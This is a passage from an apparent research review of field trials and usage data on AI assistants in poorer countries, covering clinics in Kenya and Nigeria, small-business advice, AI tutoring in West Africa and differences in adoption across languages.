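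The effect depended on how often clinicians acted on the advice. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a change small enough to be chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the tool's effect on treatment errors tripled. Coaching may not explain all of this, because Penda had also improved the tool's speed and instructions.

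Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, at least over those 11 weeks. The share of visits in which the first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but hardly changed among those who could not.

However, it isn't clear that patients recovered any better. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had follow-up data for less than 40% of visits. When two reviewers read the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study and helped write it.

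Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to measure patients' health, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged which cases were treatment failures.

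Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other group.

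The trial doesn't rule out a modest health benefit from AI Consult, though a large one is unlikely. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Deaths and hospital admissions are rare in primary care, so a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in them.

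In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly or started treatment for high blood pressure, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than different care. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, although this comparison leaves out the cost of building and supporting the tool.

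Clinicians also ignored much of the advice, and better advice would do little for patients whose clinicians don't act on it. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

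Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI might help more in clinics with weaker care than Penda's. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, and an earlier reminder system without AI had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% for some common conditions. A Nigerian study partly tests this suggestion, because its health workers made many mistakes without AI.

### Two verdicts on the same patients

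*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 community health workers and 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Nobody acted on the health workers' plans, so the study measured the quality of their decisions, not changes in patients' health.

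Health workers reported in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care, and they changed prescriptions for more than half of the patients, but the doctors saw little improvement. The doctors had found an error in 64% of the original plans. The model's feedback reduced the share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share that lacked necessary instructions by 2.2 points, from 41%. It had no detectable effect on diagnoses and slightly increased the number of tests that the doctors considered useless.

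The feedback had mixed effects on laboratory testing. After reading it, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug. Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive.

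Academic doctors who read the records of 59 patients were more impressed. The researchers chose these patients because the treating doctor thought the original plan was especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans.

| | Academic doctors, from the records | Doctors who treated the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error (%) | 63 | 93 |
| Change after AI feedback (points) | −15.8 | −3.6 |
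| Original plans that risked long-term harm (%) | 20 | 47 |
| Change after AI feedback (points) | −8.4 | −6.5 |

Neither change in the last column is statistically significant. The two estimates for long-term harm are close, so the groups may disagree less about serious risks than about errors in general. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have understood the future risks better, or the treating doctors may have known that a patient wouldn't stick to more aggressive treatment.

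Other studies, including those at Penda, rely on doctors who read records. These reviewers can tell whether a plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom. The model can't detect missed symptoms from the record either. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the treating doctor's description of the patient instead, its advice on tests improved, but it still recommended more than one change per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

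Given the health workers' own notes, the model suggested nearly four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Doctors can also be wrong, and some suggestions that departed from the doctor's plan may have been good. Even so, letting health workers choose whether to accept AI advice offers limited protection against bad advice.

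### Is imperfect AI good enough where care is scarce?

Supporters of AI in poorer countries often argue that imperfect advice is better than none. Rutunda and colleagues argue more narrowly that the convenience of asking questions directly in Kinyarwanda may outweigh the small loss of quality compared with having them professionally translated into English. Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026) reports that Rwanda and Ghana are adding AI diagnostic tests to their national health insurance schemes. It also warns that language models can give confident but false answers.

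The argument for AI advice is strongest when a leading model advises a health worker who has nobody else to ask. The Rwandan study suggests that such a worker would get better advice in Kinyarwanda than a local GP would give her. How much her patients would gain is less certain, because neither the trial in Kenya nor the one in Nigeria showed that better advice led to better health. Both trials also tested tools for clinicians, so their results may not apply to a parent at home, who has no one to examine the child and may leave out the most important symptom.

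The argument is weaker for other models and other users. Meditron was unusable in Kinyarwanda, and small models that run locally often gave harmful answers in Hausa. People also almost always have some other advice, and an assistant below the break-even accuracy can harm a family that trusts it. Anyone who says a service is good enough therefore needs to show which fallback it improves on, in which language and for which decisions.

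A common objection to judging AI only by whether it beats local care is that people shouldn't have to accept a lower standard because they are poor or speak Kinyarwanda. Under that test, the standard falls as local care gets worse. Where informal providers recognise tuberculosis 5% of the time, an assistant that recognised it 20% of the time would pass, although nobody would offer it to patients in Boston. Running costs don't justify a lower standard in Rwanda, since the extra tokens for 15 million answers would cost only about $13,500 a year. Better training data would cost more, but a developer could spread that cost over everyone who uses the language.

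Both positions can be right, because the first compares AI with what people would use without it and the second compares it with what English speakers get. In the remote-clinic example, a family would lose 8.3 per illness while the weaker assistant was withheld until it matched the English version, and 3.8 per illness indefinitely if it were released and never improved. It makes sense to offer an assistant that is better than what people would otherwise use, while continuing to work on matching the English version.

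The two positions conflict more seriously when AI takes money or attention away from other care. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial (Okeke, 2023) in which posting one extra doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved the quality of care and patients' health. The AI trials in Kenya and Nigeria haven't yet shown a comparable effect on health. AI costs far less than a doctor, so a smaller benefit could still be worth paying for, especially where no doctor is willing to go. But a health ministry that could afford a doctor should compare the AI assistant with that doctor rather than with an unstaffed clinic.

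## Field trials in schools, on farms and in small firms

The effects of AI advice are easier to detect in schools and small firms than in clinics. Few patients in the Kenyan clinics had a bad outcome with or without AI, whereas researchers can measure every pupil's test scores and every shop's revenue, which can change within months. Trials in schools and firms have found clearer effects than those in clinics, including worse results for some users.

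### A business adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a 2023 trial with 640 small business owners across Kenya. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or worked in information technology, and just over half had completed college. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners access to an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and replied over WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which the researchers expected to have little effect.

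The team spent months working on the instructions for the adviser and asked Kenyan entrepreneurs to comment on the adviser's replies. The instructions told the model to suggest three to five strategies that suited an owner with little money, and to reply in the language of the question. The team warned users that some of the advice might be wrong. Owners then reported their weekly and monthly sales and profits in four surveys, the last ending in early November.

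Otis and colleagues found that the adviser made no detectable difference on average. But among firms that had been performing below the median, those with the adviser had sales and profits nearly 10% lower than similar firms without it. Firms above the median may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain. After a correction for the number of comparisons, a difference as large as the one among weaker firms would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the adviser had no effect, compared with 9% for the stronger firms.

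Owners of weaker and stronger firms asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they followed different suggestions. In each group, the median owner who used the adviser received 15 suggestions. Among weaker firms without the adviser, 41% of owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points, but had no clear effect on the share among stronger firms.

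*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that price cuts and advertising often cost the weaker firms more than they brought in. Owners of stronger firms picked ideas that suited their own business. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

This explanation fits the data, but the trial didn't test it directly, because it randomised access to the adviser, not which advice owners followed. If the explanation is right, the average quality of a set of suggestions is a poor guide to its value. Owners who can pick out the good suggestions gain from a mixed set, but those who can't may be better off with no advice. The health workers in the Nigerian clinic study also had trouble telling good advice from bad.

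An online experiment in Argentina had the opposite result. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a fictional firm's problem from several documents and write a reply to their boss. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 SD among people with less education and by 0.83 SD among those with more, which closed three quarters of the gap between them.

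The results probably differ because of the task. The Argentine participants were given all the relevant facts, and the same reply would have been good whoever sent it, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper had to work out which of 15 suggestions suited her customers. The two experiments also measured different things, since a well-written plan can score highly and still lose money.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) suggests that AI may be particularly useful to novices and to non-native speakers who deal with global markets, mainly because it helps people with little expertise develop ideas. The weaker Kenyan firms got plenty of ideas from the adviser but still earned less. Lu and colleagues also cite a study of 291,314 product launches, in which the share of distinctive products fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. If every shop in a market follows the same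 advice to cut prices, they may all lose. A trial with 640 firms spread across Kenya can't measure that loss, because few of the firms compete with one another.

It is also unclear how many owners in the comparison group used AI anyway. In Otis and colleagues' data, 36% of participants used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but according to their magazine article, 80% had never used any such tool. If the 36% figure is right, the trial partly compares a tailored adviser with ordinary ChatGPT.

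### AI tutors in West Africa

Pupils in three West African countries have taken part in trials of AI tutors. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) studied an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria. In Ghana, the school network Rising Academies tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education technology organisation Fab AI, reports a trial in maths lessons in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone.

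| | Nigeria | Ghana | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,328 pupils in 9 schools | About 1,000 pupils in 11 schools | 1,763 pupils in 48 classes |
| Assignment | By pupil | By school | By class |
| Assistant | Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4 | Rori | Guided Learning, a feature of Gemini |
| Planned use | Twelve 90-minute sessions in six weeks | Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | Two of four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks |
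| Comparison group | Usual lessons, no extra sessions | Usual lessons, no Rori | Usual lessons for all four periods |
| Gain (SD) | 0.24 in English | 0.36 in maths | 0.26 in maths |

These are large gains. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in poorer countries' schools, in which the median effect on test scores was 0.10 SD. But each of the three results is less certain than it appears in the table.

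In Nigeria, only 64% of the pupils with a place in the programme and 50% of the others took the final test. The comparison would be biased if weaker pupils were more likely to miss the test in one group than in the other. The effect remained positive when the researchers allowed for this by trimming the group with more test-takers. However, much of the effect came from one large school. Without it, the gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. The schools' own English exam provides better evidence, because it covered the whole year's work and the researchers didn't write it. Pupils in the programme scored 0.21 SD higher on that exam.

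In Ghana, Rising Academies assigned whole schools to use Rori or go without it, so differences between the 11 schools could explain part of the gain. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies*, a forum post, reports that a quarter of the trial's 637 pupils dropped out. Larger studies should show whether Rori also works elsewhere. J-PAL, a research centre that runs field trials, describes one in 24 other private and government schools in *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings*. It aims to measure how much pupils' gains depend on how closely a school follows the programme. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,260 pupils with Rori and 1,271 without it. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a full-scale trial across different kinds of school.

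The trial in Sierra Leone has the strongest design of the three, although Google was testing its own product. The researchers published their plan in advance, and a separate company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The trial included only 48 classes, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

None of these results provides much evidence about low-resource languages. The Nigerian pupils were learning English. In Sierra Leone the lessons were probably in English, since the researchers tested pupils' English reading to see whether it affected how much they gained.

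### Extra time and teachers' guidance

Pupils in the Nigerian programme could get up to 18 more hours of English than the comparison group, so some of their gain may come from the extra study rather than from AI. Comparing them with pupils who spent the same afternoons with a teacher and a textbook would have separated the two effects. Rori's users also got an extra hour of maths a week. But in Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced half of the ordinary maths lessons, so both groups were scheduled for the same amount of maths.

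Even there, the trial measured the combined effect of the assistant and the lesson plan built around it. Teachers set a goal for each lesson, wrote opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion at the end. A local monitor at each school charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes followed this lesson plan. *Teaching with Gemini* calls the teachers' work as essential as the software. A pupil who uses the same app alone at home may learn less.

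The Nigerian teachers also kept pupils on task. Each session began with a prompt that told the model to act as a tutor and to use names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria. Since every pupil got the same prompts, the trial can't show whether the local details helped.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that pupils gained about 0.03 SD for each day they attended. They project that a full school year would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. The higher figure would exceed the 2 SD that Benjamin Bloom reported in 1984 for one-to-one tutoring. They assume that the last week of the year would add as much as the second week of the programme, which a six-week trial can't establish.

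In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who were already doing well gained most. In Sierra Leone, the gain was 0.195 SD larger for each SD a pupil had scored above the average at the start. If that pattern holds across the range of starting scores, a pupil one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD and a pupil one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Nigerian pupils from better-off homes also gained more than poorer pupils, some of whom had hardly used a computer before. Google's researchers suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back. If so, more accurate answers alone would do little for them.

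### Learning that lasts

An AI assistant can improve a pupil's homework without teaching her anything. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. All then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 0.28 SD higher straight away and 0.21 SD higher a week later.

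The benefit seemed to depend on how students used AI. Those who had it write for them produced essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than that group's. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept most of their gain on the later test. This is weak evidence that the type of use caused the difference, because students chose how to use AI and only 9% of users relied on it purely to do the work. A randomised trial in Türkiye is consistent with this pattern. Secondary pupils who had practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than pupils who had never had access to it.

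The tests in Nigeria and Sierra Leone measured what pupils could do without AI, which is better evidence of learning than marks for assisted work. But pupils took them as the programmes ended, so the results do not measure how long any gains lasted. In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues examined 52 studies able to show cause and effect. They concluded that the evidence does not yet show whether gains last, and they found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens inequality in education.

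Averages across many studies are a poor substitute for such evidence. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pools 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses, found severe publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. A September 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI in maths, listed by Stanford SCALE, found no sign of such bias and an average gain of 0.57 standard deviations. That is about twice the gain in Sierra Leone, so a ministry that planned around the average might see a smaller gain than it expected.

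The value of an AI tutor also depends on whether someone can correct its mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared AI with human tutors for 165 pupils in five British schools. Expert tutors read every message from LearnLM, Google's teaching model, before the pupil saw it, and approved 76% of them after changing at most one or two characters. Pupils who used LearnLM did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Few schools in poorer countries could pay an expert to check each message, and the trial doesn't show how pupils would have done without these checks.

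### Tools for teachers

Some AI tools are for teachers instead of pupils. In Sierra Leone, hundreds of teachers have received tools that help them prepare and teach lessons. Walker and colleagues describe a trial of a similar tool for secondary teachers in Türkiye. The tool had no clear effect on test scores overall, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been performing below the median. Pupils' motivation and confidence also fell, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI.

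The Turkish teachers mostly used the tool to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. As in the Kenyan business trial, the harm occurred where the person judging an open-ended tool's output had a weaker record. In a trial with tutors in the United States, by contrast, the assistant suggested what an expert might say next in a tutoring session, and pupils of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors gained most. This may be because specific advice at the moment of decision requires less judgement than material that a teacher has to check and adapt, but the trials also differed in many other ways.

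### Farms

The trial with Kenyan business owners comes closest of these to testing AI farm advice. About 19% of the participants worked in agriculture, and between 7% and 9% of the questions concerned crops or livestock. One user asked how a maize farmer could earn more without spending more when pests were damaging crops nearby. Another reported buying better chicks on the adviser's recommendation and selling them for 250 to 300 shillings each instead of 150. This is one person's account, and the researchers measured sales and profits, not harvests.

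The Indian trial of monsoon forecasts measured what farmers planted, but it can't replace a trial of AI advice. Everyone in a village gets the same forecast, and researchers can check it against the rain. An AI adviser writes a new answer to each question, and it can misinterpret the question or apply a good forecast to the wrong crop. Trials of fixed text messages have the same limitation.

Trials had not yet established how the AI farm services in Kenya and Bihar affect harvests. Future trials would need to record what farmers plant and apply, how much they harvest and what they earn after paying for inputs. A farmer who follows advice on fertiliser may harvest more maize and still lose money if the fertiliser costs more than the extra maize is worth. Advice that raises profits in a wet year may also fail to do so in a dry one.

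The effects of advice are hard to detect when few people follow it. Suppose good advice raises the harvest by 10% for farmers who follow it, but only 30% of those who receive it do. The average harvest then rises by only 3%. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect, a trial would need about 11 times as many farmers as it would if everyone followed the advice.

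### Comparing a better assistant with a worse one

Most of these trials compare people who have an AI assistant with people who don't. They measure how much an assistant improves on what people would otherwise use, but not how much more people would gain from better answers. Comparing results across countries can't isolate the effect of answer quality, because a trial in Ghana and one in Britain also differ in their pupils, teachers, subjects and hours of use.

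Some education experiments vary the assistant. In the Turkish maths trial, a third group used a version of the same model that had hints from teachers and instructions not to give away answers. These pupils scored 0.18 SD higher on the later exam than those who used the ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same tool. In four, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The other two found no clear benefit.

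Walker and colleagues describe a larger trial in Taiwan, in which 770 secondary pupils used the same GPT-4o tutor during a five-month programming course. For some pupils, the software chose each practice problem according to how they were learning, while others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on a final test taken without AI, and beginners and pupils at less selective schools gained most. This is close to the comparison needed to study the answer gap, because similar users received two versions of one service and were then tested without it.

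Improving a tutor can thus produce a gain more than half as large as the whole gain from Gemini in Sierra Leone. But these experiments changed how the tutor taught. They didn't test whether pupils learn more from a model that is better at Kinyarwanda, or from answers based on the local syllabus rather than a foreign one. The most helpful answer for a learner can also differ from the most complete one. In another study in Walker and colleagues' review, American students who got the answer and an explanation at once learned more than those who had to work through hints, which is the opposite of the Turkish result. A model's accuracy in two languages is therefore an uncertain guide to how much pupils would learn in each.

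### A trial of answer quality

To measure the losses the answer gap causes, researchers would have to give similar people in the same place two versions of an assistant that differ only in quality. Suppose pupils in Kigali who study maths in Kinyarwanda are randomly assigned to three groups. The first gets the current version of an AI tutor, the second gets a version with better Kinyarwanda and material from the Rwandan syllabus, and the third has its usual lessons. All the pupils take the same test three months after the tutoring ends.

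Suppose that, compared with the fallback, the current version raises scores by 0.20 SD and the improved one by 0.25 SD. The difference of 0.05 SD is the loss from the lower quality. The language stays the same throughout, whereas switching bilingual pupils from Kinyarwanda to English would change both the quality of the answers and how well the pupils understood them.

Cost may be one reason such trials are rare. A simple trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is 400 pupils per group for the gain of 0.20 SD but 6,400 for the difference of 0.05 SD. Assigning whole classes would raise the number further. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce it, by about half if those scores explained half the variation in results. Researchers could also start where the difference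 in quality is large, for instance by comparing a leading commercial model in Zulu with a weak open-weight one.

That raises an ethical problem, because the researchers would knowingly give some people worse advice. They can avoid it by testing an improvement as it is released. The developer could give the better version to a random half of the schools first and to the rest a few months later, so nobody would get a worse service than they already had. There was a similar opportunity in the Gemini trial on 18 November 2025, when Google moved the pupils from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro with three weeks to go. Because all the pupils changed at the same time, researchers can't separate the effect of the new model from everything else that happened in those weeks. Moving half of the 24 Gemini classes first would have allowed a comparison, although probably one too small and too short to detect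 a modest difference.

Trials with adults could measure profit, harvest or recovery from illness instead of test scores. In all trials, researchers would also need to grade a sample of each version's answers to users' real questions and record which answers people act on. Otherwise, they would struggle to tell whether a finding of no difference meant that quality matters little because users or their teachers catch the mistakes, that the two versions were equally good in practice, or that hardly anyone followed the advice.

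## Who uses assistants, in which language, and how far they trust them

In most of the field trials, researchers gave people an assistant and showed them how to use it. Outside those trials, people decide whether to ask an assistant, in which language, and whether to act on the reply. These decisions determine the number of questions and the follow rate, two of the four terms used to calculate the loss from the answer gap.

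### How many people use AI

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code). Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 15.4% in the Global South. The second-quarter figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 2025 figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

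| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Difference (points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Since early 2025, AI use has grown at almost the same rate in both groups, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Microsoft calls this a widening divide because the North has gained more percentage points.

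Roughly two thirds of AI users live in the Global South. This estimate follows from the worldwide usage rate of 18.8% in the second quarter, which is possible only if the South has about four fifths of the world's working-age people. A group that large must include China, whose main language has plenty of text, so the South's share of users is not the same as the share who get worse answers.

Countries within each group differ widely. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter and ranked 46th of 147 economies, according to the South African news site IT-Online. In the second quarter, the figure was 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates and 13.4% for Thailand, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

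Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised usage records from its own products, which it adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The estimates are probably least certain where most people go online by phone, because they depend more on the adjustments there. The measure counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who asks every day, and it may miss a farmer who phones an advice service that runs on AI.

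Anthropic measures how much people in each country use its assistant, Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a value of 1 means that a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Singapore scored 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, which means that use per working-age person was roughly 20 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Microsoft's much smaller ratio is consistent with this because it compares two large groups of countries and counts users of any generative AI product, rather than how much they use it. Claude is also popular with programmers, and coding made up over half of its use in India and about a third worldwide.

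Daniel Björkegren of the Center for Global Development observes that the gap between rich and poor countries seemed to shrink in OpenAI's data on ChatGPT from 2024 to 2025, but grew in Microsoft's more recent data. Both trends could be real, since the data cover different products and periods.

People in poorer countries may also use different assistants. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant, is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It suggests this is because people don't need a credit card to use DeepSeek and because firms such as Huawei have promoted it there. In medical tests, some models lost much more accuracy than others when the questions were in Swahili or Zulu instead of English, so scores for the best American assistants may not reflect the quality of the answers many Africans get. On the Rwandan health workers' questions, DeepSeek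 scored lower in English than Gemini and GPT-4o.

### Does poor language support keep people away?

Much of the difference in use is unrelated to the quality of answers. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing Microsoft's first-quarter figures by these shares suggests that roughly 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI, which reduces the difference from 12 percentage points to about 7. Basic digital skills are also less common in the South.

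Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate the effect of language from these other causes. They sorted languages into three groups, mainly by how much text each has in FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They then used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, and matched these languages with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 147 economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, compared with 21.3% in the others.

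Countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer, so the team reweighted the comparison group. They estimated how likely each country was to have a low-resource main language, based on its income per person, electricity, internet access and age structure. They gave more weight to the comparison countries that looked most like the low-resource group on these measures. For example, the use of assistants in Cambodia would be compared mainly with use in poor countries that have higher-resource languages, and hardly at all with use in Canada.

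A regression on the reweighted data predicted that 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI if language were no obstacle. Actual use was 10.0%, which is 2.1 points, or 17%, lower. This shortfall is less than a fifth of the unadjusted difference of 11.4 points, so most of that difference is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38% of actual use. Misra and colleagues also calculated the shortfall in three other ways. The four results range from 1.7 to 2.3 points, and two of their confidence intervals just include zero. The reweighting relies heavily on a few comparison countries, so the comparison group provides only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries.

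The study's classification of countries may hide part of the effect. Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource, apparently because French is an official language, although most people there speak other languages at home. Benin is also in the high-resource group, but Côte d'Ivoire is in the low-resource group even though its official language is also French. If people in Chad use AI less because assistants handle their home languages badly, including Chad lowers the high-resource group's average and makes the shortfall look smaller. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

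The study could also overstate the effect of language, because it doesn't control for schooling or literacy. People who read with difficulty may avoid a text chatbot however good its answers are. If such people are more common in countries with low-resource languages, the estimated effect of language includes some of the effect of schooling.

The study also didn't measure answer quality, so it can't show that bad answers keep people away. A lack of advertising in the local language could have the same effect. It would have been better evidence if the shortfall had shrunk as models improved, but the study detected no change between 2024 and 2025. The estimated change was 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. That interval is wider than the 2.1-point shortfall itself, so the shortfall could have changed a good deal undetected.

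South Korea offers some evidence of this kind. Its rate of AI use rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 57%, while the US rate rose by about 25%. Microsoft attributes part of South Korea's growth to improvements in the models' Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. Microsoft gives a similar explanation for Japan, where use has also grown quickly.

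However, South Korea's government also adopted new AI policies at the same time, and in April 2025 a craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli brought in many first-time users, who hardly needed the model to be good at Korean. Much more text also exists in Korean than in Kinyarwanda or Hausa. South Korea's experience makes it more plausible that people use AI more when it improves in their language, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in Rwanda.

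### Homework in English

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied what people asked the free version of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and in which language, between April and September 2024. They took a random sample of up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, and left out anyone with fewer than five conversations. The final sample had 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations from 227 countries and territories.

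An AI model sorted the conversations into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care (which includes health) and leisure. Its labels agreed well with those of two human readers. In two thirds of countries, schooling was the main purpose for most users. Schooling was more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with the logarithm of income per person), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). Fewer than 10% of users had household tasks or personal care as their main purpose.

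These differences affect the loss, because a wrong answer about an essay usually does less harm than one about a child's fever. If the pattern still holds, the average question in poorer countries may have lower stakes than the examples from medicine suggest. But counting only each person's main purpose misses occasional health questions, which could account for much of the loss. Uses also differ between groups. Björkegren cites a study of gig workers in India and Brazil in which health was among the top uses of ChatGPT.

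Daepp and Slaughter compared the share of chatbot users who mostly wrote in English with the estimated share of the population who know English. The share of users was lower in Europe and the Americas, but tended to be higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

They then compared how often people used each language with how well models scored in it, on average, on MMLU-ProX, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Use was low for languages with scores below about 65 and generally rose with the score above that. Even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. The average score was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania and 41.3 for the five African languages.

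People may try their own language, get poor answers and switch to English, as the students in Curaçao and Aruba may have done. But differences in who uses chatbots could produce much the same pattern without anyone switching. If a tenth of a country's people know English and they are also the people with computers and university places, most chatbot users will write in English however well the model handles the local language. Schooling was also the main use, and many pupils in Africa get their homework in English.

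The sampling could also explain part of the apparent threshold. A language spoken in only one country could account for at most 250 of the 54,841 users. If half of all users mostly wrote in English, those 250 would be less than a hundredth of the number writing in English, even if the model handled the local language perfectly. This can't explain the result for Arabic, which is the main language of some 20 countries. Still, 65 is better understood as a rough feature of one dataset than as the level of quality at which people start to use their own language.

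The data are also more than two years old. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, and note that ChatGPT use in poorer countries then grew dramatically. Students may just have been the first users there. Models have also improved, and the best now answer medical questions almost as well in Swahili as in English. Some people who stopped using their own language with assistants in 2024 might now get good answers in it, but they won't find out unless they try again.

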